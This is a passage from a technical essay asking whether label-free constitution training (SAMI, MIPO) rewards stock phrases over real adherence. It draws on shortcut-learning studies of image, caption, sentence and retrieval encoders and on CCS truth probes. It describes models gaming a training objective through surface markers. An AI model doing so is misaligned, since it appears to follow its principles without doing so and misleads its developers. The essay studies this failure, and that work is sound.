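The effect is weaker if only one of the two constitutions has a stock phrase, because half of the loss terms then fade while the other half keep their push of 0.27. Those remaining terms also fade once the model uses the phrase reliably, because a response without it is then improbable under the constitution that has the phrase. If the model omits the phrase in only one of 148 responses under that constitution, its absence also provides 5 nats of evidence for the other constitution.

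The calculation may overstate how much the substance contributes. A language model's probability for each token depends on the tokens before it. After "Ahoy, matey", more pirate talk is likely even if the constitution asks for formal prose, so later pirate words do less to distinguish the two constitutions. An opening phrase can likewise reduce the 1 nat that the substance would otherwise contribute, because by the chain rule each token adds only the information about the constitution that earlier tokens have not already provided.

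The numbers change a great deal if the training code averages log probabilities over length. In an appendix, Fränken and colleagues mention a normalisation based on "the average sequence length across responses". They don't give a formula, and their printed loss function doesn't include this step, though the code could apply it earlier. If the code does normalise this way and both responses have 50 tokens, it would divide every log probability by 50.

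| | Gap before the phrase | Push | Gap after the phrase | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log probabilities | 1 | 0.27 | 6 | 0.0025 |
| Divided by 50 tokens | 0.02 | 0.495 | 0.12 | 0.470 |

With averaging, the phrase barely reduces the training that the substance receives. Dividing by 50 also makes every gradient 50 times smaller, but this matters little because AdamW and RMSprop, the optimisers that Fränken and colleagues used, rescale gradients by their recent size.

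The push on the phrase doesn't fade either, so training keeps making the phrase more probable. Reducing the push to 0.05 would now take a total gap of about 150 nats, which is more than one phrase could plausibly produce. A difference that runs through the whole response could produce it, whether that is better content or just a change of tone or vocabulary. Averaging therefore helps against one-off phrases but not against markers that recur in every sentence. Length can also be a surface marker. Fränken and colleagues add that their normalisation implicitly rewards longer responses, and the dialogue responses did grow longer during training.

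MIPO's push fades more slowly for a different reason. MIPO uses the DPO loss, and Xiao and colleagues show that the push in DPO depends on how much training has widened the gap between the two responses' log probabilities relative to the frozen starting model. The push therefore starts at 0.5 for every pair, even if the starting model already writes a strong marker. If training widens the gap by 5 nats, the constant $\beta = 0.1$ shrinks this to 0.5 in the loss, and the push is still 0.38. The gap would have to widen by 60 nats for the push to fall to 0.0025. Fading gradients are therefore a much weaker reason to expect shortcuts from MIPO than from SAMI with summed log probabilities.

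DPO has another loophole. Its loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so the loss can fall while both become less probable, as long as the rejected response drops further. Xiao and colleagues observed the chosen responses becoming less probable when they trained Mistral 7B with DPO. A model trained with MIPO could likewise widen the gap by avoiding generic answers, without becoming more likely to write the tailored ones in its training data.

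### Why the marker may come first

Fading gradients keep the model from learning the substance of the principle only if it learns the marker first. Research on image classifiers gives some reason to expect that it will. Neural networks tend to learn simple features before complex ones, and may stop learning after the simple ones, a tendency known as simplicity bias.

Harshay Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made images by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so a network could classify the images by either half. When they shuffled the digits after training so that they no longer matched the photographs, accuracy fell to about chance. Shuffling the photographs made almost no difference. The networks had learned the digits, the simpler feature, and ignored the vehicles, which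 were just as informative. In other synthetic data, the networks relied on the simple feature even when the complex one predicted the category better.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2021) proposes the same fading gradient as a mechanism for shortcut learning. Once an easy feature makes the network confident, harder features stop receiving the gradient they need to develop. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this with two interlocking crescents of points. The network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates when the crescents overlap horizontally, but when a narrow gap separates them, it relies on horizontal position and largely ignores the vertical.

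Simplicity is hard to define for real data, and later work has looked at a feature's "availability", meaning how easily a network can extract it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied availability separately from how well each feature predicted the category. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but adding even one hidden layer made networks rely too much on the more available feature. In *Can Contrastive Learning Avoid Shortcut Solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) prove that an image encoder trained with a contrastive loss can reach the optimum while discarding a useful feature.

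A stock phrase is probably an easy feature for a language model to learn. The model can often copy the phrase from the constitution in the prompt, whereas answering with calibrated confidence requires it to estimate its own accuracy on each question. A phrase also takes the same form in many responses. SAMI averages the gradient over 128 queries at each step, so the contributions of a repeated phrase add up. Good answers about locks and pumpkin pie have less in common in substance, so their contributions reinforce each other less. This explanation is an inference from how the training works, and the image experiments don't test it.

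The networks in Harshay Shah and colleagues' study started from random weights and trained until they classified their data almost perfectly. SAMI, by contrast, starts from a pretrained model and takes only a few small steps in each iteration, probably not enough for the push to fade much. The process could still build up between iterations. If the first model uses a marker a little more often than the base model did, the next one trains on more pairs that the marker already separates.

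### The same problem in skill discovery

Researchers in reinforcement learning met this problem before anyone applied mutual information to constitutions. In unsupervised skill discovery, an agent learns a range of behaviours without any reward for completing a task. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity Is All You Need*, give the agent a randomly chosen skill number $z$ and let it act. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability $q(z \mid s)$ that the agent had skill $z$ from the state $s$ it reaches, such as the position of its body and limbs. The agent's main reward is

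$$\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that skill. The average of this reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and states. With $n$ equally likely skills it can't exceed $\log n$, the same ceiling as InfoNCE's. The skill number has the role of the constitution, and the states have the role of the response.

The method taught simulated robots to run, jump and flip without any reward for doing so. But behaviours can be distinguishable without being very different. Suppose a four-legged robot has two skills. It could walk ten metres east for one and ten metres west for the other, or it could stand still and raise a leg slightly higher for one than for the other. If the discriminator can tell the two skills apart, each solution earns one bit, and standing still is easier to do reliably.

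Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, which introduced the LSD method. They argue that objectives based on mutual information usually favour static skills over dynamic ones. In their comparisons, earlier methods often made a simulated robot take up different poses instead of travelling. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) point out more generally in *METRA* that mutual information depends on whether behaviours are distinguishable, not on how far apart they are. In *UpSkill*, which adapts skill discovery to language models, Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe later methods that favour long-term differences to avoid trivial short-term ones.

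Both remedies add a measure of distance. LSD learns a map $\phi$ from states to points and rewards the agent for moving far across the map in the direction that its skill specifies. The map must satisfy

$$\lVert \phi(s) - \phi(s') \rVert \le \lVert s - s' \rVert$$

so it can't turn a small movement into a large one. The robot has to change its state a great deal to earn a large reward. METRA measures distance by the number of time steps needed to get from one state to another, which also works when the agent sees only camera images. With these changes, the agents learned to travel.

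Text has no equally obvious measure of distance. A suitable measure would place a calibrated answer far from an overconfident one, but would barely separate two answers that differ only by a disclaimer. Counting changed words would often do the opposite, since replacing "certainly" with "possibly" changes one word and a disclaimer can add ten. The comparison with robots is also imperfect because the robot agents began with no knowledge of what a skill number should mean, whereas a language model has read a lot of text in which people give instructions and others carry them out.

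### What the starting model contributes

This prior knowledge is the best reason to think that label-free training can work despite these arguments. Many different models, with or without shortcuts, would score equally well on the objective, and training reaches one near the starting point. If the base model already writes somewhat shorter summaries when asked to be concise, a few small training steps will make them shorter still. A model that does the opposite of what every constitution says would score just as well, but training is unlikely to reach it from that starting point.

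Markers may even help the model follow the principle. In ordinary text, an author who writes "step by step" usually goes on to give steps. Because a language model conditions on its own earlier words, making that phrase more probable should also make the steps more probable. The same dependence between tokens that lets an opening phrase account for gains in the objective that would otherwise come from the substance can therefore also lead the model to produce the substance.

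Some sample responses from Fränken and colleagues support this view. Asked how to pick a lock, the base Mistral 7B gives instructions. After SAMI training, it opens with "I understand your request", which could be a stock phrase, but its conduct changes too: it warns that picking locks is often illegal and recommends a licensed locksmith. It is debatable whether this is the right answer, but it is the kind of answer its constitution described.

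The argument holds only to the extent that the starting model links principles to behaviour. Govande tried to have Llama 3.1 8B Base generate its own training responses but found that this gave too little signal to learn from, so an instruction-tuned version wrote them instead.

How reliably wording shows that a text follows a principle probably also varies between principles. "Step by step" is a fairly reliable sign that a text contains steps, but "please consult a professional" is a poor sign of doubt, because people who write for medical and legal websites add it whether or not they are sure of their claims.

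## What did contrastive training on images and captions show?

Experiments with image networks trained without labels are only indirect evidence about principle training, but many of them are unusually well controlled, because researchers could add a shortcut to the training data, remove it from the test data and measure what else the network had learned.

### Lens fringes and colour

Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, cut pairs of neighbouring patches out of photographs and trained a network to predict which of eight positions one patch occupied relative to the other. The photograph supplied the answer, so nobody had to label anything. They expected that the network would have to recognise objects and their parts to do this, for example to place a cat's ear above its face.

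They took precautions to keep the network from finding easier solutions. They decided against training it to spot a patch from a different photograph, because colour and lighting would give the patch away. They left a gap between patches so that lines and textures wouldn't run from one into the next, and randomly moved each patch by up to seven pixels.

The network still learned a shortcut from coloured fringes in the images. Some camera lenses make the green part of the picture slightly smaller than the red and blue parts, which leaves fringes that vary across the frame. The network could use these to work out where in the frame each patch came from, and therefore how two patches were arranged. Doersch and colleagues noticed the problem because some patches that the network treated as similar came from the same part of the frame regardless of what they showed. To check, they trained another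 network to predict a patch's position. On the tenth of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Choosing the best tenth makes the network look more accurate than it was overall, but the error rose to 0.321 when they removed the difference between green and magenta, which supports their explanation.

Colour was again a shortcut in contrastive training. SimCLR, a widely used method from 2020, makes two random crops of each photograph. It trains an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, to give those two crops similar numbers and crops of other photographs different ones. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so an encoder can match them without recognising what they show. SimCLR therefore also distorts the colours of each crop at random. Chen, Luo and Li (2020) report in *Intriguing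 Properties of Contrastive Losses* that the encoder learns significantly worse features without this step.

*Understanding the Role of Equivariance in Self-supervised Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) points out that an encoder that has learned from this distortion to ignore colour loses information it needs for tasks such as classifying flowers. Length poses a similar problem in principle training. A developer who made all responses equally long would remove a surface marker, but also most of what "summaries should be concise" means.

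### Two encoders with the same loss

The proof by Robinson and colleagues that an encoder can reach the lowest loss while discarding a useful feature starts from a definition of suppression. Suppose every image has several independent features, such as colour, shape and texture, with values $z^1, \dots, z^n$. The encoder $f$ turns an image $x$ into a point $f(x)$ on a sphere. It suppresses feature $j$ if, for any two values $a$ and $b$ of that feature,

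$$P(f(x) \mid z^j = a) = P(f(x) \mid z^j = b)$$

An encoder that suppresses shape scatters squares over the sphere exactly as it does circles, so nobody could tell an image's shape from its point. An encoder distinguishes a feature if it never maps images with different values of that feature to the same point.

The loss is InfoNCE, written here for one image $x$, another version $x^+$ of the same image, and $m$ other images $x_i^-$:

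$$\mathcal{L}_m = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{f(x)\cdot f(x_i^-)/\tau}}\right]$$

This is the cross-entropy from the earlier two-by-two example, with the similarity between two points in place of a log probability. The temperature $\tau$ determines how much the most similar mismatches count. As $m$ grows, the loss divides into two parts. One is smallest when both versions of an image land on the same point, and the other when the images spread evenly over the sphere.

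An encoder that outputs only an image's colour maps both versions of the image to the same point, because they have the same colour. If the colours spread evenly over the sphere, so do the images, and the encoder reaches the lowest possible loss while suppressing shape. An encoder that outputs only shape reaches the same loss and distinguishes shape perfectly. Robinson and colleagues' first proposition is that, for any feature, some encoder with the minimum loss keeps it and another discards it.

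The proof assumes that there are infinitely many mismatched images and that features vary continuously and evenly over a sphere. Under these assumptions, any single feature is enough to identify the matching image. Colour is enough, for example, because practically every image has its own. With only ten colours, about a tenth of the mismatched images would share the right one, and the encoder would need other features to exclude them. Principle training can come closer to the proof's conditions than most image data does, because with two constitutions, a phrase that always appears under one and never under the other is enough to tell them apart.

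Robinson and colleagues' second proposition is about features that stay constant within a comparison. Suppose all the images in each comparison have the same shape, but the shape varies between comparisons. Shape then can't help the encoder find the match, and they prove that every encoder with the minimum loss suppresses it. To separate the images as well as possible, the encoder has to spread both squares and circles evenly over the whole sphere, so the two distributions are identical.

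For principle training, this supports holding unwanted differences constant across a pair. It doesn't imply that SAMI makes a model lose information about the query, which is constant in each of SAMI's comparisons. An encoder needs the whole sphere to separate its images, but a language model has no such limited space to fill, so SAMI's loss doesn't push it to discard what both responses share.

### When a lower loss goes with worse features

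Robinson and colleagues tested these ideas on two artificial datasets. Trifeature has 100,000 images, each with one of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Each STL-digits image is a photograph of an object with nine copies of a handwritten digit placed on top. The researchers trained SimCLR encoders on each dataset, froze them, and trained a linear classifier to read each feature from the encoder's output. If the classifier fails, the encoder has lost the feature or stored it in a form that is hard to use.

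Across 33 Trifeature encoders, a lower contrastive loss was associated with fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. Across seven STL-digits encoders, it was associated with fewer errors on the digit and more on the object. Colour was the easy feature, since the classifier could identify it well even from an untrained encoder's output.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they may seem. The encoders were trained with different settings, including temperature, but Robinson and colleagues calculated all the losses at one temperature to make them comparable. An encoder trained at another temperature had been minimising a somewhat different loss. The correlations therefore compare training settings rather than follow one network as its loss falls. STL-digits provides more direct evidence. When the mismatches were too easy, the classifier recognised objects less well after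 training than before it, so training had removed usable information that a random network still contained. Harder mismatches improved the suppressed features but made the easy features worse.

Wang and colleagues altered each image at random, for example by rotating it, and trained an encoder so that the alteration could be identified from its output. This objective maximises the mutual information between the alteration and the output, so it is closer to SAMI's in one way: the alteration has the role of the constitution. They tried seven kinds of alteration on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Quarter-turn rotations and vertical flips produced encoders from which a linear classifier recognised objects with more than 60% accuracy. The other five did not significantly improve on the 34% of an untrained encoder, even though the training loss for one of them, conversion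 to grey, fell almost to zero.

A network can detect a grey image without knowing what it shows, but it is easier to tell whether a picture of a horse is upside down after recognising the horse. Wang and colleagues prove that information about the object almost always helps to predict the alteration, but they also describe an exception in which the alteration appears as extra numbers attached to the image. A simple encoder can then read those numbers perfectly and still classify objects no better than chance. A principle in a constitution would be like rotation if a language model's response could reveal it only by following it. But a model can reveal almost any principle by naming it, which is more like attaching the extra numbers.

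### How little it takes to suppress a feature

Chen and colleagues varied the strength of the competing feature. In one experiment, they put two handwritten digits on a canvas, kept one at 20 by 20 pixels and enlarged the other. They then measured how accurately a linear classifier could identify the small digit from the encoder's output.

| Width of the larger digit (pixels) | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
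|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 39.9% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7% | 98.3% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 20.3% |
| Untrained network | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.5% |

At the higher temperature, enlarging the neighbouring digit from 40 to 60 pixels cut accuracy on the small digit from 98.3% to 24.9%, not far above that of an untrained network, even though the small digit itself hadn't changed. With equal-sized digits, accuracy stayed at about 99% with as many as eight on the canvas, so the encoder could handle several objects in principle.

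A second experiment used photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, with handwritten digits overlaid on them. As the number of different digits increased, the encoder represented the digits better and the photographed objects worse. A network trained on the object labels was hardly affected. The digits didn't predict those labels, so using them wouldn't have improved its predictions. Training on labels doesn't always prevent the problem, though. In the earlier experiment with digits above cars and trucks, both the digits and the vehicles predicted the label, and networks trained on labels ignored the vehicles.

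In the third experiment, Chen and colleagues added a shortcut to each image: a random number stored in extra channels beside the red, green and blue ones. SimCLR's random cropping and colour distortion didn't change these channels, so both versions of an image had the same number. On CIFAR-10, a number of fewer than 15 bits was enough to make the encoder ignore the picture completely. Other contrastive losses and larger batches (the groups of images that the loss compares) didn't prevent this.

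InfoNCE has a ceiling of ten bits when it compares 1,024 images, which helps explain why so few bits make a difference. Once the random number supplies those ten bits, the picture can add little. Raising the ceiling by one bit requires doubling the batch size, so a ceiling high enough for a 30-bit number would require more than a billion images in every batch.

### Captions as bags of words

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, applies contrastive training to images and their captions, with a separate encoder for each. Training makes each image more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and each caption more similar to its own image than to the other images. The calculation uses a grid like SAMI's.

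In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested whether CLIP and three similar models use the order of words in a caption. A bag of words is a text's words without their order. The models had to choose between a correct caption, such as "the horse is eating the grass", and one with the same words rearranged, such as "the grass is eating the horse". A model that used only the bag of words would be right half the time. CLIP was right for 56% of spatial relations and 61% of verbs. BLIP, another image-text model, was right for 66% of spatial relations and 56% of verbs. BLIP did much better at matching properties to objects, with 88% compared with CLIP's 62%.

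CLIP used word order, though much less than a reader would, so it isn't strictly a bag-of-words model. When it had to pick the original caption from five orderings of the same words, it was right 46% of the time on one dataset and 59% on another, compared with 20% by chance.

To find out why, Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of every caption in a standard retrieval test. The model had to find a correct caption for each of 5,000 images from COCO, a collection of photographs with five captions each. With normal captions, BLIP ranked a correct caption first for 81% of images and CLIP for 50%. With shuffled captions, the figures were 69% and 34%. They describe losses of this kind as marginal, but that understates the loss for CLIP, which was about a third of its correct answers. Still, each model ranked a correct caption first for well over a thousand images without any grammar.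 Some of the loss may also have come from the models having rarely seen shuffled text in training.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that the training data does little to make a model learn word order. A batch rarely contains one caption about a horse eating grass and another about grass eating a horse, so the words "horse", "grass" and "eating" are enough to match the caption to its image. A model can therefore do well on the training objective while ignoring word order. This explanation is a hypothesis about training, because they tested finished models. An earlier experiment they cite supports it. Replacing captions with bags of words during training did not significantly hurt the resulting model's ability to classify images.

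The same problem can occur with a constitution. "Be concise unless the user is upset" and "be upset unless the user is concise" contain the same words, but no sensible person would write the second as a principle. If no pair in training differs only in the part of the principle that matters, the objective doesn't reward attention to that part.

### Tests with shortcuts of their own

The obvious remedy is to add rearranged captions to training as hard negatives. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this, CLIP's score on ordering COCO captions rose from 46% to 86%. But Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *SugarCrepe* that many such tests can be passed without looking at the image. The programs that generated the wrong captions had produced implausible text, like "olives and grapes inside a plate", or strings of words that weren't sentences. Hsieh and colleagues had one model that scores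 plausibility and another that checks grammar each choose the caption it scored higher. On nine of ten test tasks, these text-only models matched or beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

CLIP's low scores still count against it after this finding, because it did poorly even though the implausible wording of the wrong captions could have helped it. The improvement after training with hard negatives is less convincing, because CLIP could have learned what a scrambled caption looks like. To check this, Hsieh and colleagues built a new test of 7,512 examples. ChatGPT wrote plausible wrong captions, people removed any that happened to be true of the image, and a program balanced the examples so that neither plausibility nor grammar favoured the right answer. Training with hard negatives brought only limited improvement on this test, and Hsieh and colleagues concluded that earlier results had "hugely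 overestimated" its benefits.

The new test can still contain cues that the two blind models don't detect. Hsieh and colleagues knew of one such cue and avoided it by leaving out captions made wrong by adding "no" or "not", which are recognisable from those words alone. A written antithesis could create the same problem in training on principles if it consistently contains words that its principle lacks.

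### Numbers planted in images and captions

Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) studied the closest match to a keyword that reveals a constitution in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*. They gave every training image its own number, drew the digits across the top of the image and added them to the end of its captions. For example, a caption about a baseball player at bat ends with "1 0 1 9 9 2". The original picture and caption remained, so a model that learned everything useful would do at least as well as before.

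The experiments used a pretrained CLIP and VSE++, a smaller model trained from scratch. The score is the sum of six success rates, in percent, for finding captions from images and images from captions, so the maximum is 600. The table gives scores on test data that contained no numbers.

| Model and dataset | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 |
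| CLIP, COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 |
| VSE++, COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 |

Random guessing would score about 3.2 on Flickr30k's 1,000 test images and 0.6 on COCO's 5,000, so VSE++ had learned almost nothing about the pictures. CLIP kept 80% of its score on one dataset and a third on the other, and on both it did worse than before fine-tuning. When the test data did include numbers, both models scored perfectly. A developer who tested only on data like the training set would have concluded that the method worked extremely well.

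In control experiments, adding numbers to only the images or only the captions didn't harm CLIP and barely harmed VSE++, so the digits weren't just covering up useful information. They did much damage only when the model could use them to match an image with its caption. Giving every pair the same number also didn't harm CLIP, and the damage grew as the numbers identified the pairs more precisely.

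A stock phrase in principle training should behave similarly. If it appears under every constitution, it is harmless to the objective, like the constant number. If it includes a word from one constitution, such as "insightful", it links the response to its source as the digits link a caption to its image. However, real phrases identify the source less reliably than planted numbers do, and they may be part of a good answer.

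Bleeker and colleagues also argue from theory that contrastive training will discard details that only some captions mention, because an encoder will keep only what it needs to match the caption at hand. For example, one caption might describe "a couple of boats and a red car", while another places the same boats and car on a street. The argument depends on an assumption, since InfoNCE does not penalize keeping extra information. The experiments with planted numbers are better evidence because they measured how much the models lost.

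### Where these weaknesses stand

Later work has narrowed the problem but not solved it. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) notes that few methods specifically address feature suppression, and that one remedy, training the model to also reconstruct its input, requires too much computation at CLIP's scale. Bleeker and colleagues tried two remedies, including Robinson and colleagues' implicit feature modification, but neither brought the models back to the level they reached without planted numbers.

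The title of a more recent paper, *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), attributes the fault to the comparison between image and caption, not to either encoder. If that is right, the encoders still contain the missing information but the matching doesn't use it, so CLIP has not suppressed it in Robinson and colleagues' strict sense. The distinction matters for language models too, because an ability that a model has stopped using should be easier to restore than one it has lost.

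All these results are about encoders that learn by matching images with captions, so they don't establish how well the AI assistants of 2026, which write text about an image, handle word order. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspected that language models could help. They noted that Imagen, an image generator that encodes its prompts with a language model, did better on similar tests, while generators that used CLIP had trouble depicting relations.

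### How far the analogy goes

The image and caption experiments used fixed data, with numbers that Bleeker and colleagues chose and that stayed equally reliable throughout training. In SAMI, the model writes the responses it trains on, so it can create the marker itself and use it more in later iterations. Checking the data before training would reveal planted numbers but could miss such a marker, so a developer would have to check the responses from every iteration.

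An encoder also has an easier job than a language model. It only has to tell images apart, so once a number does this, it can drop the rest of the picture without raising its loss. A language model that opens with "Ahoy, matey" still has to write the summary. Applied to text, Robinson and colleagues' definition would mean that the substance $S$ of a response to query $X$ has the same distribution under any two constitutions $c$ and $c'$:

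$$P(S \mid X, C = c) = P(S \mid X, C = c')$$

The summaries could still be good. They would just be no more concise under "concise" than under "lengthy".

Pretraining probably gives language models some protection against shortcuts. When Chen and colleagues added random bits to images, a network that learned by reconstructing its input was affected far less than the contrastive encoders. Language models similarly learn to produce whole texts before SAMI begins. CLIP's drop in performance shows that fine-tuning can damage what a pretrained model already does well, but CLIP was fine-tuned on entire datasets, whereas the final SAMI version of Mistral 7B is six small steps from its base model.

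Principle training is more vulnerable to shortcuts because it compares fewer alternatives. In a large batch of images, about half the pairs share the same one-bit number, so the encoder still needs the pictures to find the match. SAMI compares only two constitutions at a time, so a single bit is enough to find the match.

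## Do label-free methods for text settle on the wrong feature?

Networks that learn from text without labels make mistakes like those of the image encoders. Some of the evidence comes from encoders for sentences and documents, and the rest from attempts to find what a language model represents as true without giving it any answers. These attempts are closer to principle training because they too start from a pretrained language model and try to bring out a concept it has already learned.

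### Length as a cue for meaning

SimCSE is a contrastive method that trains an encoder to give similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings. It feeds each sentence to the encoder twice. Dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on each pass, makes the two outputs slightly different. Training treats them as a matched pair, as SimCLR does with two crops of a photograph. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *ESimCSE*, point out that the two copies in a matched pair always have the same length, while mismatched sentences usually don't. The encoder receives each word's position, so it can use length to find the match.

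To check whether it does, they compared SimCSE's scores with reference similarity scores on seven collections of sentence pairs. SimCSE's scores were too high throughout, by an average of 16.34 points when the two sentences differed in length by more than three words and 18.18 points when they differed by three or fewer. The average gap of 1.84 points varied widely between collections. It was more than 7 points on two of them, but 4.83 points in the opposite direction on another.

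Their remedy repeats a few random words in one copy of the sentence ("I like like this apple"), which changes its length but hardly changes its meaning. This and a technique for supplying more mismatched sentences together reduced the average gap to 0.71 points and raised the correlation with the reference scores from 76.25 to 78.27. The two largest gaps fell only from 7.63 to 6.99 and from 7.07 to 4.83. Much of the average improvement came from other collections, where the gap moved towards or below zero. The results support the claim that SimCSE uses length, but the effect is modest and the remedy only partly removes it.

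Wu and colleagues also tried grouping the training sentences by length, so that mismatched sentences would be similar in length. This made little difference, and some groupings lowered the score. They suggest that the encoder saw too few different comparisons within each group. Their cut-offs were also only three to eight words, and most Wikipedia sentences are longer, so length probably still varied a lot within the largest group.

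### Retrievers that miss the answer

A dense retriever is a search tool that separately encodes a question and a document as lists of numbers and scores the document by how well the two lists match. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested what these scores depend on. They used Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked individual facts, and wrote 250 questions for each test. Each question came with two documents that differed in one controlled respect.

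In one test, each question came with two documents, only one of which contained the answer. For the question "What is the sister city of Leonessa?", one document opened with a sentence naming the answer, the French town of Gonesse, and the other opened with a different sentence about Leonessa. Contriever, a retriever that learns without labels by matching passages from the same document, gave the document without the answer a higher score on average. Fayyaz and colleagues attribute this to its training. Two passages from one document usually share a subject, so Contriever can match them without learning what would answer a question.

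In the other tests, both documents contained the answer. The retrievers scored the answer sentence alone higher than the same sentence followed by the rest of the article. They also gave higher scores to documents that gave the answer at the beginning, spelled a name exactly as the question did, or mentioned that name more often.

Fayyaz and colleagues then tested whether these preferences outweigh the presence of the answer by having retrievers choose between two documents. One named the subject of the question twice and added a sentence about it that didn't contain the answer. The other had the answer sentence in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. Guessing would pick the document with the answer half the time. Contriever picked it for one of the 250 questions, and the best of the eight retrievers picked it for 20.

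Most of these retrievers had learned from labelled examples, so labels alone don't prevent the problem. Fine-tuning Contriever on questions with labelled passages raised its recall among the top ten results of an ordinary search test from 41% to 71%, but on the adversarial pairs it chose correctly in only two of 250 cases, up from one. Few real documents combine as many misleading cues as these pairs do, but the result shows that a model can improve greatly on the usual test while remaining almost as easy to mislead.

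### Topic in place of style

Principle training can reward wording when the developer wants content. Researchers who train encoders to recognise writing style have the reverse problem. They usually treat two texts by the same author as a matched pair and texts by different authors as mismatched, assuming that each author has a consistent style. But authors also tend to return to the same topics, so an encoder can often match their texts by topic instead of style.

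Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, measured how much this matters on Reddit posts. They trained encoders on 210,000 sets of three posts, with two by one author and one by another. The other author's post came from anywhere on the site, from the same forum, or from the same conversation, where the topic is usually similar. The table gives the probability that an encoder rates a random same-author pair as more similar than a random different-author pair, so guessing scores 0.5.

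| Source of the other author's post in training | Tested on random posts | Tested on the same forum | Tested on the same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Anywhere | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Same forum | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Same conversation | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The encoder trained on random posts did best on random posts, but it did worst of the trained encoders on posts from the same conversation. A developer who tested only on random posts would have chosen the encoder that relied most on topic.

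In another test, the encoder had to match a sentence either with one in the same style about something else or with a paraphrase in a different style. It matched by style 5% of the time before fine-tuning, 24% after training on random posts, and 42% after training on posts from the same conversation. Even the best encoder matched by content more often than by style, though the task is hard because the paraphrase shares many words with the original.

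Wegmann and colleagues examined which posts the best encoder grouped together and found that it had picked up typing habits. In one group, 97% of posts had no final punctuation mark, compared with 37% elsewhere. In another, most posts had a particular kind of apostrophe. These are reasonable features for an encoder of style, although the kind of apostrophe may depend on the writer's phone. The choice of posts had made topic less useful for identifying the author, so the encoder learned other features that were useful. But topic was not removed completely. As Wegmann and colleagues note, if one post in a conversation mentions "my husband" and another "my wife", the content alone suggests that different people wrote them.

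### Searching for truth through consistency

A language model can write something false, such as a common misconception, even when its internal activations distinguish true statements from false ones. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding that distinction without labels.

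CCS turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two statements by adding "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other. Researchers run the language model on each statement and record its activations, the numbers that one of its layers produces. They adjust these numbers to remove most of the difference due to the words "Yes" and "No". Then, without changing the language model, they train a probe, a simple formula that converts the activations into a probability that the statement is true.

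If the probe gives the two statements probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, the loss for the pair is

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is zero when the probe assigns one of the statements a probability of zero. Without the second term, a probe could reach zero loss by assigning 0.5 to every statement. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

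The loss has no term for truth. Burns and colleagues hoped that truth would be one of very few features in a language model with this kind of consistency, so that a probe with a low loss would probably have found truth.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the loss doesn't distinguish truth from other properties. For any property that some questions have and others lack, such as an even number of words, a probe can give "Yes" a probability of one and "No" a probability of zero when a question has the property, and do the opposite when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every pair, so the probe is optimal even though it detects only that property.

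They also prove that if the loss treats high and low probabilities symmetrically, any probe can be turned into a probe for any other yes-or-no property without changing its loss. The new probe replaces both probabilities with one minus their value on every question where the two properties differ. Like Robinson and colleagues' proof about image encoders, these proofs show only that bad solutions exist. A real probe is a simple formula and may be unable to detect whether the number of words is even. Which solution it reaches depends on the features that stand out in the activations.

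### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews, which the probe had to classify as positive or negative. Their main model was Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. Besides CCS, they tried two standard methods that find the largest differences or the clearest clusters in the activations. With ordinary prompts, all three methods classified the reviews well.

The researchers then added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The two standard methods now separated the prompts by their last word. The CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, split into groups, and many identified the planted word with 100% accuracy.

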